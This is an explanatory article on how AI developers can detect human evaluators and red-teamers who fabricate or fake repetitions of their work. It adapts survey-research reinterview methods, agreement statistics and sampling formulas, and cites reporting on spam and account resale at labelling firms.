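# Detecting fabricated or unrepeated results from human evaluators and red-teamers

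## What can be fabricated, and why it is hard to see

AI developers depend on paid workers to label training data, compare and grade models' answers, and try to make the systems misbehave before the public does, which is called red-teaming. Some of these workers invent a rating, copy one from another item, or report a test they never ran. Survey researchers have written about the same problem since the 1940s, when they called it the "cheater problem" in interviewing, and they have been trying to catch it for much longer than AI developers have.

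An evaluator is a person paid to label data or to rate or compare a model's outputs. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI's contractors for ChatGPT read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of answers. In the simplest version of the task, the evaluator sees two answers and clicks on the better one. That click is all they produce, so the record can be the same whether they read both answers carefully or read neither.

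An expert grading a long answer, such as a several-page financial analysis, against a list of criteria could read one page and make up plausible scores for the rest. This is hard to detect because most professional tasks have no objective test. A computer can check whether a piece of code runs, but not whether an analysis or an advertisement is any good. For the same reason, AI companies pay professionals to write grading criteria and ideal answers, work that takes several hours per task and that 科技迷M (2026) describes in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them").

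Finally, a red-teamer's finding might be that a certain input made a model give instructions it should have refused, or that fifty attempts on some topic produced no failures. Someone else can try the input behind a reported failure, but the only evidence for the fifty attempts and their results is the red-teamer's word, unless the developer kept a log.

### Fabrication, falsification and the problem of intent

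Fabrication means reporting work or results that the worker invented in whole or in part. Falsification, which includes fabrication, is any knowing departure from the required procedure that makes the record untrue. For example, an evaluator fabricates a score by scoring an answer without opening it, and falsifies the record by skipping the second half of an answer against instructions and then certifying a full reading. The distinction blurs in practice, and *Falsification in Surveys* (DeMatteis, Young and colleagues, 2020), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research and the American Statistical Association, drops it and uses "falsification" for everything.

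An unrepeated result is one reported as an independent repetition when no repetition took place. An evaluator who has to grade the same answer again a week later looks up the old score and enters it. A red-teamer claims that an attack worked five times out of five after running it once. People treat agreement between repetitions as a sign of quality, so the fake repetition makes the data look better than a real one would have. DeMatteis and colleagues describe a similar case in a South African panel study, where interviewers collected finger-prick blood samples for HIV tests. The researchers expected about 30 percent of the women to test positive, but all of one interviewer's respondents did. The laboratory found that their samples came from a single source.

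These definitions depend mainly on the word "knowing." Evaluators have not falsified anything if they conscientiously prefer different answers, click the wrong button because they are tired, or misread the guidelines for a month because they were badly trained. Carelessness is the hardest to distinguish from falsification, because someone who skims thinking it is fine hands in the same work as someone who skims knowing the rules forbid it.

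DeMatteis and colleagues show how hard intent is to prove using the household roster, the list of residents that an interviewer draws up before choosing whom to interview. Suppose a reinterview (a second contact with the household to check the first) turns up an adult who is missing from the list. The interviewer may have left her off deliberately so that the person who answered the door would be selected. He may also not have asked whether anyone else lived there because nobody had trained him to, or the respondent may have forgotten her. An audio recording might settle it. Without one, the missing adult is a reason to check the interviewer's other households, and only a pattern across them, with adults repeatedly missing and the person at home repeatedly selected, starts to suggest falsification. Similarly, a single bad rating is a reason to check the evaluator's other ratings, but it is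 not enough to suggest fabrication.

### The forms it takes

The survey shortcuts in the left-hand column below come from DeMatteis and colleagues. The other two columns describe, by analogy, what the same shortcuts would look like in AI work, whether or not anyone has documented them there.

| In surveys | In labels and ratings | In red-team findings |
|---|---|---|
| The interviewer invents a whole interview | The evaluator rates items without opening them | The red-teamer invents an output, or a search that never happened |
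| The interviewer asks a few questions and fills in the rest alone | The evaluator reads the opening of an answer and scores every criterion | The red-teamer runs some of the required attempts and reports all of them |
| The interviewer codes an occupied home as vacant | The evaluator marks a hard item as broken or out of scope | The red-teamer declares an area untestable |
| The interviewer enters "no" to avoid follow-up questions | The evaluator picks "no problem" because "problem" requires a written explanation | The red-teamer leaves out a partial failure to avoid writing it up |
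| Someone copies a record and alters a few entries | The evaluator reuses scores or comments across items | The red-teamer submits one failure several times in new wording |
| The supervisor fakes the check | The reviewer approves work unseen, or copies the first rating as the second | A second tester confirms a failure without running the input |

Of 140 cases of fabrication that the US Census Bureau confirmed between 1982 and 1985, 72 percent were completely invented interviews and 17 percent were occupied homes coded as vacant. Whole invented interviews are easier to catch than single invented answers, so the first figure overstates their share of all fabrication. Partial fabrication can be skilful. In one large health survey, interviewers spoke to the household, typed age, sex, insurance cover and chronic illnesses into a notes field, and later completed the rest of the interview themselves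 from those notes.

Spagat points out in *Comment on “Don’t Get Duped”* that a copied interview looks real when read alone because its answers came from a real interview, whereas an interview made up from scratch may contain odd patterns. A copied comment on a model's answer should look real for the same reason. The reader has to see both the original and the copy to notice the duplication.

The bottom row of the table has the least evidence behind it. DeMatteis and colleagues knew of no documented case of a faked reinterview. They still considered the risk real where supervisors check their own teams, and they recommend that people with no part in the project do the reinterviews. One survey dataset gives some support to this concern. It contained long strings of duplicated answers that clustered by supervisor, which is hard to explain if interviewers were acting separately.

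### The missing witness

Survey researchers can check for fabrication by asking respondents whether the interview took place. In a small study of land reform in a former Soviet country, the directors grew suspicious of paper questionnaires that had no dirt or creases. When they revisited a tenth of the households behind the clean forms, none reported having been interviewed, which made a statistical argument unnecessary.

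A label usually has no such witness. Only the evaluator knows whether she read the two answers. The ChatGPT users whose prompts Cox writes about can't confirm it, because the contractors never meet them or see their usernames, and a user has no way of knowing whether a particular rating happened. A second evaluator can judge the same item but can't confirm that the first one did. Comparing their labels doesn't settle the question either, since two honest evaluators may disagree, and someone who picks between two answers by coin toss will match a careful colleague half the time.

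So the evidence has to come from repeating the work, from logs of how the evaluator did it, or from comparison with other records. All of these are indirect. For example, a log can show that a page stayed open for four minutes, but not that anyone read it. Red-team findings are somewhat easier to check, because another person can run the reported input, at least while the developer keeps the same version of the system available.

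Secrecy makes fabrication harder to detect. Spagat quotes survey methodologists who say that many organisations prefer to keep incidents confidential. He says that when he shared evidence of fabrication in some Iraqi polls with the companies involved, they answered with a letter from their lawyers. AI data work can be secretive too. 科技迷M follows a contractor whose managers never told her whose model she was training, and most of the workers in the article asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

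### What has come to light in AI work

*The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) describes a 2025 Inc. magazine investigation of Scale AI, which supplies labels and ratings to AI developers. Working from internal documents and interviews with former contractors, Inc. reported that "spam" flooded a Scale programme for training Google's AI systems between March 2023 and April 2024. The programme, "Bulba Experts", was meant to employ people with expertise in the relevant fields. Scale's documents described the spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said that many spammers got paid anyway, and that some whom Scale caught returned using a VPN, which hides a user's location. A former manager who reviewed submissions said that the company ran no background checks and did not verify degrees, and recalled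 its allocation team putting 800 spammers into one group.

A Scale spokesperson said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". That reply is about what reached Google, so it is compatible with a great deal of spam arriving at Scale, as the former contractors describe. The public account includes no figure for how much got through. Scale's definition of spam also covers more than fabrication, since "incorrect information" could come from a contractor who tried but lacked the expertise.

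People also trade verified evaluator accounts, so the registered account holder may not be the person who did the work. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real or fake accounts on AI training platforms, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters raised the issue. The main platforms ban resale and say they have safeguards against it. According to the same article, Scale's internal documents showed years of trouble with fraudulent and duplicate accounts.

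AlgorithmWatch's reporters went undercover in the trade in worker accounts for *Scams and Shadow Workers*. They posed as a Spanish resident, and a man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an account in that name on Outlier, Scale's platform for AI trainers. He used a residential proxy, a service that makes traffic appear to come from an ordinary home, and claimed to get ten such accounts ready for work each day. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID. They also paid another seller $100 for an account and received only a demand for $50 more. They then used a Romanian alias to offer 40 percent of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the tasks. Six people in Kenya responded, including one who said the Canadian owner of his current account gave him half.

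This is good evidence that a market exists but weaker evidence of its size, because the reporters never obtained a working account and the sellers had an incentive to exaggerate. Outlier did not answer directly when AlgorithmWatch asked whether it could be certain that the registered person did the work. It said in a statement that every contributor must pass identity verification, that it monitors behavioural signals in real time, and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. One respondent's complaint lends this some support. He said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and he could not work out why.

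A rating from a rented account may be genuine, and the person who gave it may be careful and well qualified, but the record is wrong about who made the judgement. This matters most for repeat ratings, because one person working through two accounts could supply both the first rating and the supposedly independent second one. No such case has appeared in the reporting on Outlier, though the accounts for sale would allow it. Contractors can also use AI to do the work, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) covers some who reportedly lost their jobs for doing so.

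### Why people do it

Survey methodologists often borrow a model of white-collar fraud from the criminologist Donald Cressey, who in 1953 identified pressure, opportunity and rationalisation as its three factors. Remote piecework seems to create at least the first two, although the evidence on pay is more mixed than one would expect.

Interviewers in sub-Saharan Africa have given poor pay as a reason for fabricating data. In Germany, interviewers who visited homes and earned a fee per interview recorded fewer names in a section on respondents' social networks than telephone interviewers who earned an hourly wage, and fewer names meant fewer follow-up questions. But the two groups also differed in how closely they were monitored, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pay. Another team compared telephone interviewers on piece rates with telephone interviewers on hourly pay and found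 no difference in how they handled questions that trigger follow-ups. A laboratory experiment randomly assigned the form of payment, then asked interviewers both to conduct real interviews and to fake some. The form of payment made no difference to the real interviews and some difference to the style of the fake ones. Because the experimenters told interviewers to fake interviews, the result cannot show whether piece rates lead interviewers to start fabricating.

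The evidence is firmer for inexperience. DeMatteis and colleagues conclude that research largely supports the suspicion that newer interviewers falsify more. Experience with the particular survey also seems to matter, since the falsifiers on one German panel were new to that survey but not to interviewing. Experienced interviewers who falsify tend to do it in smaller ways, by faking part of an interview or coding a home as ineligible. The case for workload rests mainly on plausible argument. Long questionnaires and hard-to-reach households make fabrication tempting, and two large US surveys did find more falsification in cities, where people are harder to reach.

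AI evaluators do report being under pressure. A communications specialist told bianet's *Humans in the machine* that the client on her project sharply reduced the time allowed per task and that workers lost their pay for tasks that ran over, while the workforce tripled. Such conditions reward cutting corners. No study cited here has measured whether evaluators respond by fabricating more, or how much more.

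### Base rates and false alarms

Anyone who checks for fabrication needs to know three rates. The base rate is the share of all work that is fabricated. The detection rate is the share of fabricated work that a check flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest work that the check flags as suspect.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 ratings are fabricated, a base rate of 2 percent, and that a check flags 80 percent of the fabricated ratings and 5 percent of the honest ones. It flags 160 fabricated ratings and 490 honest ones, so only about a quarter of the 650 flagged ratings are fabricated. At a base rate of 20 percent, the same check flags 1,600 fabricated ratings and 400 honest ones, so four-fifths of the flagged ratings are fabricated. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, the fabricated share of the flagged ratings is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 −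 *b*)).

The same check can be sensible where fabrication is common and unjust where it is rare. Survey researchers have measured base rates from a small fraction of one percent in census work to about half among a handful of interviewers already under suspicion. Very crude checks do badly almost everywhere. According to Briefly, Scale barred users in some countries from its projects to curb cheating, and a rule like that excludes every honest worker in those countries along with the cheats.

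Auditors cannot work out the base rate of fabrication from the cases they catch until someone has measured the check's detection rate. For example, 160 confirmed fabricated ratings could mean 200 in all if the check finds 80 percent of them, or 1,600 if it finds 10 percent.

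## Repeating a sample of the work

The most direct way to find out whether someone did the work is to repeat some of it. Survey organisations do this by reinterviewing respondents. *The 1992 Teacher Follow-Up Survey Reinterview and Extensive Reconciliation* lists four traditional reasons for doing so: to detect deliberate falsification, to evaluate interviewers, and to estimate the variance and the bias in respondents' answers. These purposes call for different questions. If a household reports two different incomes a week apart, researchers learn something about income questions but little about the interviewer, so reinterviewers checking for falsification mostly ask about the original interviewer's visit.

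### How a reinterview works

The US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey collects information on work and unemployment from about 60,000 households a month. *Using Statistical Models for Sample Design of a Reinterview Program*, by Li, Brick and colleagues, describes the survey's reinterviews using data from 2004 to 2006.

Each month the Bureau selected about 2 percent of interviews to recheck. It first chose interviewers, selecting each one between one and four times in fifteen months, and newer interviewers more often. It then chose five cases from a newer interviewer's workload, or eight from an experienced interviewer's. Regional offices could add cases of their own choosing. DeMatteis and colleagues report that other surveys recheck roughly 5 to 15 percent. They say interviewers should know that someone will check their work but not when.

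The sample has to include homes that the interviewer recorded as vacant. Reinterviews of about 56,000 households in a survey that followed the 1990 US census found 420 whole-household fabrications. Interviewers had coded 32 percent of these as vacant, so a check limited to completed interviews would have missed them.

The Census Bureau aims to recontact a household within two weeks, while people still remember the visit. The reinterviewer usually telephones first because it is cheaper, and visits if that fails. She asks only a few questions: whether an interviewer came to the address, who lives there, and whether the interviewer asked about certain topics and used a laptop. Some programmes add a few questions from the survey itself, as *A Poisson Model of Response and Procedural Error Analysis* (1989) describes for the Bureau's survey of income and benefits.

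The reinterviewer then compares the answers with the original record. If she thinks falsification explains a discrepancy, she reports it immediately to the programme supervisor, who reads the notes from both interviews. The supervisor clears the case if the cause was a faulty instrument, a mistake by the reinterviewer or the respondent, or an honest mistake by the interviewer. If he can't rule out falsification, he has to investigate the rest of the interviewer's current assignment.

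The supervisor may confirm the falsification or clear the interviewer. A case is "still suspected" if the full investigation didn't settle it, and "inconclusive" if information is missing. Of 44,777 randomly selected cases, reinterviewers suspected 319. Supervisors confirmed 41 of these and cleared 139, while 65 were still suspected and 74 were inconclusive, so as many cases were left unresolved as were cleared. Some investigations may have stopped early because the Bureau had already caught the interviewer falsifying other work.

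### What reinterviews have caught

Schreiner, Pennie and Newbrough (1988) analysed Census Bureau surveys from 1982 to 1987, using the falsification study that produced the 140 cases described earlier. According to DeMatteis and colleagues' summary, reinterviews confirmed 83 percent of suspected falsifications, and falsification rates ranged from 0.4 to 6.5 percent across surveys. Li and colleagues call some of the findings tenuous because five years of work produced only 205 confirmed cases.

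The 83 percent figure is hard to reconcile with later Current Population Survey data, in which supervisors confirmed only 13 percent of suspected cases. The most likely explanation is that the two studies started counting at different points. The later study counted every discrepancy that a reinterviewer thought might be falsification, before anyone had looked for an innocent cause. Someone planning random checks of evaluators should probably expect a confirmation rate closer to 13 percent, with many suspicions that turn out to be unfounded and many that nobody can resolve.

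### What a reinterview misses

Respondents do not reliably report whether they were interviewed. In an early study of recontact by Hauck (1969), which DeMatteis and colleagues cite, 14 of 100 people who had not been interviewed said they had. At that rate, a reinterviewer who reached every household would still miss about one in seven invented interviews. Respondents also forget real interviews, which puts honest interviewers under suspicion.

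Many households can't be reached. Savage reports in *Moving from Decentralized to Centralized Reinterview* that the completion rate for reinterviews on the National Crime Victimization Survey fell from 79 percent in 2013 to 73 percent in 2016. If Hauck's error rate applied to that 73 percent, the reinterviews would expose about 62 percent of the invented interviews in the sample. That estimate assumes that households with invented interviews are as easy to reach as the rest, but interviewers are more tempted to invent interviews with people they can't find. An interviewer can also make the check harder by not recording a telephone number.

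*A Literature Review of Methods to Detect Fabricated Survey Data*, by Bredl, Storfinger and Menold, describes a 1994 German survey in which the survey institute sent postcards to check a quarter of the 3,505 interviews. Sixty percent of the recipients replied, and their replies revealed problems in 15 interviews. Koch later compared every respondent's age and sex with official registers, followed up 196 mismatches, and found cheating in 81 interviews. Much of the difference arose because most respondents never got a postcard, but the missing replies also left about 350 of the selected interviews unchecked.

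Partial fabrication is harder to catch. A reinterview has to be short to avoid burdening people twice, so it can verify only a little of the original interview. If the interviewer visited, asked six questions and made up the answers to the other sixty, the respondent will truthfully confirm the visit.

Supervisors who check their own teams could fake the results. In May 2014 the inspector general responsible for the Census Bureau ordered it to create an independent system, and the Bureau moved towards centralised reinterviews. Many other organisations also run reinterviews from a central office, but they lose the supervisor's local knowledge, which can sometimes provide an innocent explanation for a strange pattern.

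### Repeating a judgement

Labels have no respondent to ask, so a developer has to repeat the judgement instead, and there are a few ways to do this.

A research team can put an item that an evaluator has already rated back into her queue without telling her. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this with annotators who rated how similar pairs of AI responses were. They saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order. The delay gives people time to forget their first rating. When the task is to choose the better response, reversing the order also exposes anyone who always clicks on the left.

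Hidden repetition can show that an evaluator's judgements are stable, but not what they are based on. An evaluator who always picks the longer answer without reading either one will make the same choice each time a pair is repeated.

Evaluators may also recognise an exact repeat. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) instead checks whether each annotator marks the same error consistently when several systems make it in translating the same text. A developer could similarly find a factual mistake that appears in several models' answers and check whether each evaluator marks it the same way every time.

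Alternatively, a second evaluator can rate the item without seeing the first rating. If one evaluator's ratings over many items have little relation to anyone else's, she probably either wasn't reading the answers or didn't understand the instructions. A blind re-rating of a single item shows very little unless the item has a clearly correct answer.

The developer can also ask the evaluator to explain a past rating. This is the closest equivalent to a reinterview, but the only person who can confirm the work is the one being checked. If the developer shows her the item, she can make up a reason even if she never read it before. If not, she may have forgotten it among the hundreds she has rated since. Neither a good explanation nor a poor one therefore proves whether she did the work. A short reason written at the time of the rating is better evidence, because the developer can check whether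 it fits the answers she rated.

Explanations are more useful for finding misunderstandings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one evaluator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both may be honest and consistent, so repeating their work would not reveal the problem, but discussing their judgments with them might.

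### How often honest evaluators agree with themselves

To interpret a failed repetition, a developer needs to know how often honest people fail to repeat their own judgments. The clearest recent figure comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on personal information about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past queries on a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better" with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

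They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. They chose the same answer again 74 percent of the time when they had originally called it much better, and 59 percent of the time when they had called it slightly better. Someone who pressed one of the five buttons at random the second time would choose the same answer 40 percent of the time.

This baseline is rough. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about eleven percentage points either way, and probably more because each person supplied several comparisons. Some of the ten people may also have been careless, though they had more reason to take care than most paid evaluators because they were judging answers to their own questions.

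Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to explain why honest people might be so inconsistent. This research shows that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In one study of political attitudes, some people who answered the same question months apart gave essentially random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues expect judgments to be stable for many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, but less stable for harmfulness, political neutrality and emotional support, which AI developers increasingly ask people to judge.

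Agreement between different people varies even more:

- For *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated AI responses, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967, where 1 is perfect.
- Human judges of persuasiveness in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed on only 56 percent of comparisons.
- Annotators comparing research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave exactly the same verdict 44 percent of the time. They directly contradicted each other only 10 percent of the time, and the remaining disagreements involved ties.

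In the last result, the annotators' measured reliability depends heavily on what counts as agreement. A developer who counted ties as failures would think these annotators far less reliable than one who counted only opposite choices. A baseline from one task and scoring method can't be applied to a different task or method.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes the part that chance would produce:

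κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Multiplying the two raters' rates of using each category and adding the products gives *p*ₑ. If both raters choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, *p*ₑ is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The same formula works for one person's first and second ratings.

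Kappa works for categorical ratings. For scores from 0 to 100, a developer can use the average gap between the two scores for each item, as *Contrastive ESA* (2026) does for translations.

Suppose several evaluators compare answers from two models, with no ties allowed, and each evaluator picks each model half the time. Chance agreement is then 50 percent. An honest evaluator reads every answer but makes the same choice only 68 percent of the time when she repeats a comparison, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Her kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.36. The table compares her with people who don't read the answers.

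| What the evaluator does | Self-agreement, same order | Kappa | Self-agreement, order reversed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both answers, but is noisy | 68% | 0.36 | 68% | 0.36 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Always clicks on the left | 100% | 1 | 0% | −1 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Looks up her first choice and enters it again | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

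The honest evaluator looks worse than two of the cheats however the developer orders the answers. She would also fall short of 0.60, which *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites as a common standard for strong agreement. Trained experts might fall short of it too. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, to measure agreement among experts. They reached 0.80 on whether a response soothed the user but only 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's view.

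### Why low agreement doesn't prove fabrication

The honest evaluator and the random clicker in the table are easy to tell apart over thousands of repeats, but their scores overlap over only twenty. The honest evaluator would repeat her own answer on ten or fewer of the twenty about 7 percent of the time, and the random clicker would do so on fourteen or more about 6 percent of the time.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 evaluators, of whom 20 click at random, and flags anyone who repeats their original answer on ten or fewer of twenty repeated items. It would flag about 12 of the random clickers and about 70 of the honest evaluators, so only about one in seven of the people flagged would be cheating. The real share would probably be lower, because this calculation assumes that every honest evaluator repeats their answer 68 percent of the time, and some are less consistent than that.

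Blind re-rating can be weaker still. In the persuasiveness task, honest judges agreed with each other 56 percent of the time. If judges choose each side equally often, someone who clicks at random will agree with them 50 percent of the time. Supporting an accusation with a six-point difference would require a very large number of items.

Dropping everyone who is inconsistent avoids accusing anybody, but it changes the data. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. They think such filtering can improve the data, and it may, but a developer who uses it to remove fraud could be removing honest people who found the questions hard.

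### Why high agreement doesn't prove honesty

An evaluator can score well by giving every item the same answer, especially when most items deserve it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a set of human ratings of summaries in which 89 percent of the scores for factual consistency were 5 out of 5. Someone who entered 5 for every summary would match 89 percent of those scores.

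A developer can use kappa to detect the rater who always enters 5 by comparing her scores with other people's. The others enter 5 in 89 percent of cases, so observed and chance agreement are both 89 percent and kappa is 0. Kappa can't be used to detect her from her own repeats, because observed and chance agreement are then both 100 percent and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

Honest evaluators also get a lower kappa when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two people each flag 20 of 1,000 answers as harmful, and 10 of those are the same. They agree on 98 percent of the answers, but their kappa is only 0.49. A developer should therefore check the rare label directly by measuring how often the evaluators flag the same answers.

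Hidden test items, which have a known answer and look like ordinary work, can fail in a similar way. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses. Annotators gave them the top similarity score of 5 in 46 of 48 judgements and never went below 4. This is good evidence that they were paying attention, but someone who always entered 5 would have got all 48 right. A better test would also include pairs that obviously deserve a 1.

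An evaluator who pastes each item into an AI model may look more reliable than an honest colleague. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) reports that when a model labeled 1,000 items twice, the two sets of labels agreed at 0.99 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. But consistent labels can still be wrong. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), an AI judge looked for problems in stories written for African communities. The passages it marked in Hausa stories matched between runs at 0.82, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Their match with the passages people marked was only 0.20, even with credit for partial overlap.

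Unusually high agreement can therefore be a reason to look more closely. If honest evaluators agree with themselves 68 percent of the time, one of them would match on all twenty repeats only about once in 2,200 attempts. But some people are more consistent than others, and some sets of items are easier, so a perfect score doesn't prove copying.

### Was the second rating independent?

All of this assumes that a second rating took place and that the first didn't influence it. A developer has to establish both separately.

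The first step is to hide the earlier rating from whoever rates the item again, along with any comments, the first evaluator's name, and signs that the item is a repeat. Some studies instead show people an existing rating and ask them to revise it. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) does this to improve ratings of translations, and compares how people revise their own ratings with how they revise other people's. Revision can produce better ratings, but a revised rating isn't independent of the first and shouldn't count as a repetition.

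Hiding the first rating on the screen doesn't help if evaluators can find it in a shared spreadsheet or get it from a colleague. The developer can test for this by keeping the true first ratings somewhere safe and putting a few deliberately wrong ratings where evaluators aren't supposed to look. If those wrong ratings come back as second ratings, someone is copying.

The two ratings should also come from separate accounts, unless the aim is to measure how consistently one person rates the same item. Because people buy and sell accounts, the developer needs to check who is using each one during the work, not only at sign-up.

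Random assignment limits the damage if that check fails. Suppose one person controls two accounts in a pool of 200. She can rate the same item twice if evaluators choose their own items, but if the system picks the second account at random after the first rating arrives, her other account has only a 1 in 199 chance of being picked. Evaluators also shouldn't be able to return an item and wait for a better one, because that would let them choose their items.

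The developer's server needs to record, for each rating, when the item was opened and when the evaluator submitted a score. If a second rating has no opening time, nobody looked at the item through the normal system for that rating. If two accounts repeatedly submit the same scores within seconds of each other, one person may be using both, or two people may be working together. Ordinary time stamps don't prove that two ratings were independent.

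Honest evaluators should agree more often on easy items than on close ones, as participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did with their own earlier choices, while someone who copies the first ratings will agree equally often on both. The developer can have other evaluators sort the items into clear and close calls, then check whether agreement between the first and second ratings is lower for the close ones. If it stays near 100 percent on items where independent pairs of evaluators agree only 60 percent of the time, the second rating probably wasn't independent.

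## How many pieces of work to check

Checking a rating properly can take as long as giving it, so a developer can check only a small part of each evaluator's work. The right number of pieces to check depends mainly on how much of their work dishonest evaluators fake, which the developer usually doesn't know.

### The chance of catching at least one

Suppose an evaluator fabricates a share *p* of her ratings and someone checks one of them at random. The chance of landing on an honest rating is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* checks all land on honest ratings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one fabricated rating is:

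1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If someone fakes 10 percent of their work, five checks will catch them 41 percent of the time and eight checks 57 percent of the time. Five and eight are the Current Population Survey's numbers for new and experienced interviewers. A 95 percent chance of catching them takes 29 checks, or 149 if they fake only 2 percent.

This formula treats every check as a fresh draw from the whole workload, as if the checker might pick the same rating twice. In a small workload that matters, because each honest rating the checker rules out raises the share of fabricated ones among the rest. If *K* of an evaluator's *N* ratings are fabricated, the exact chance of finding at least one is:

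1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If an evaluator has faked two of 20 ratings, eight checks have a 65 percent chance of finding a fake, whereas the simpler formula gives 57 percent. Sixteen checks are enough for a 95 percent chance, but the simpler formula gives 29, which is more ratings than she has done.

Both formulas also assume that a checker will recognise every fabricated rating she looks at. If she recognises only a share *d* of them, each check finds a fabrication with probability *dp*, and the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − *dp*)ⁿ.

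| Share of work faked | Share of fakes the checker recognises | Chance of a catch in 5 checks | Chance of a catch in 8 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 41% | 57% | 29 |
| 10% | 80% | 34% | 49% | 36 |
| 10% | 50% | 23% | 34% | 59 |
| 2% | 100% | 10% | 15% | 149 |
| 2% | 80% | 8% | 12% | 186 |
| 2% | 50% | 5% | 8% | 299 |

More checks also mean more false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ratings, an honest evaluator has a 77 percent chance of being flagged at least once in 29 checks. Treating a single flag as a catch therefore makes sense only when one check can settle the matter, as when a log shows that nobody opened the item. A blind re-rating rarely settles it, so the developer needs several suspicious results from the same person, which requires more checks than the table gives.

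### Who does the faking

If 100 evaluators each rate 100 items and 200 of the 10,000 ratings are fabricated, the overall fabrication rate is 2 percent. The rate is the same whether two people faked all their ratings or all 100 people faked two each.

Suppose the developer can make 200 checks. It could check two ratings from every evaluator, or pick 20 evaluators at random and check ten ratings from each. On average, both plans find four fabricated ratings, regardless of which evaluators fabricated them, but the plans differ in how many of those evaluators they expose. The table shows the expected numbers, assuming that the checker recognises every fabricated rating.

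| Who fakes the 200 ratings | Caught at least once: 2 ratings from all 100 | Caught at least once: 10 ratings from 20 | Caught at least twice: 2 ratings from all 100 | Caught at least twice: 10 ratings from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two evaluators fake all 100 of theirs | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Ten evaluators fake 20 each | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| All 100 evaluators fake two each | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

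Checking a little of everyone's work is clearly better against people who fake everything. Against people who fake a fifth of their work, it catches more of them once, but the concentrated plan catches about three times as many twice, which matters if one bad rating isn't enough to act on. Neither plan is much use against 100 people who each fake two ratings. In that case, the developer would do better to measure the problem and change whatever is causing it, such as a time limit that nobody can meet.

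Survey evidence on which pattern is more common is limited. Li and colleagues report that the Census Bureau's study of falsification in the 1980s found a very low correlation within interviewers, meaning that one falsified case was weak evidence that the same interviewer's other cases were false. Other researchers have assumed the opposite. The Bureau's finding is based on few confirmed cases, and Li and colleagues think that an interviewer who decides to falsify may well do it more than once.

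### Choosing people first, then items

Picking evaluators and then picking items from each one's work is called two-stage sampling. If the developer selects an evaluator with probability *s* and then checks *m* of her ratings, the chance of catching her is *s* × [1 − (1 − *dp*)ᵐ]. To imitate the Current Population Survey's design, Li and colleagues selected experienced interviewers in 10 percent of the months they worked and inexperienced ones in 20 percent. With perfect checks, an experienced interviewer who fakes a tenth of her cases would have about a 6 percent chance of being caught in a given month, and a new one about 8 percent. Repeated selection raises the chance to 88 percent for a new interviewer whom the Bureau selects four times in fifteen months, because it checks 20 of her cases in total.

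Innovations for Poverty Action, a non-profit that runs field surveys in poorer countries, advises choosing which households to check at random, so that surveyors can't predict them, and checking even the best surveyors throughout a survey. The sample should also include respondents whom the surveyor reported as missing or replaced. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be items that an evaluator skipped or marked as broken.

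Biemer and Stokes (1989), in *The optimal design of quality control samples to detect interviewer cheating*, give a method for finding the sample design with the highest chance of detecting cheating for a fixed budget. They treat cheating as a random event whose probabilities differ between interviewers. Their model has parameters for how often an interviewer cheats, how much she fakes when she does, and how closely the falsified homes cluster geographically. They combine it with several models of what checking costs. The best design depends on the type of cheating, so there is no single best number of checks. They applied the method to the Current Population Survey and other Census Bureau surveys.

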